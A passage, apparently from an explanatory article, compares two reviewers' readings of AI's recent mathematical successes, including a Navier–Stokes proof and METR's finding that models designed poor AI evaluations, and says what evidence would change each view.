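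The other reviewer might call it a difference in degree, and cite the same calculation as evidence. Wired, as quoted in The Week, described doing a century of work in four days as "brute force". OpenAI's staff also guided the work by choosing the problems, moving agents to the most promising one and passing the best ideas between groups. And mathematics is the field where a computer can most easily check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

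The two reviewers agree on nearly all the facts, but they are thinking of different end points. If the end point is AI transforming mathematics, the change in kind has probably already happened. But success in mathematics is much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to run a research programme, because Lean can't check the choice of what to study. METR's tests used public models, though, and the Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger, unreleased one. The second reviewer should change the entry if a model like that designs an evaluation that METR's staff want to use, and the first should reconsider if the big successes are still confined to mathematics and code at the end of 2027.
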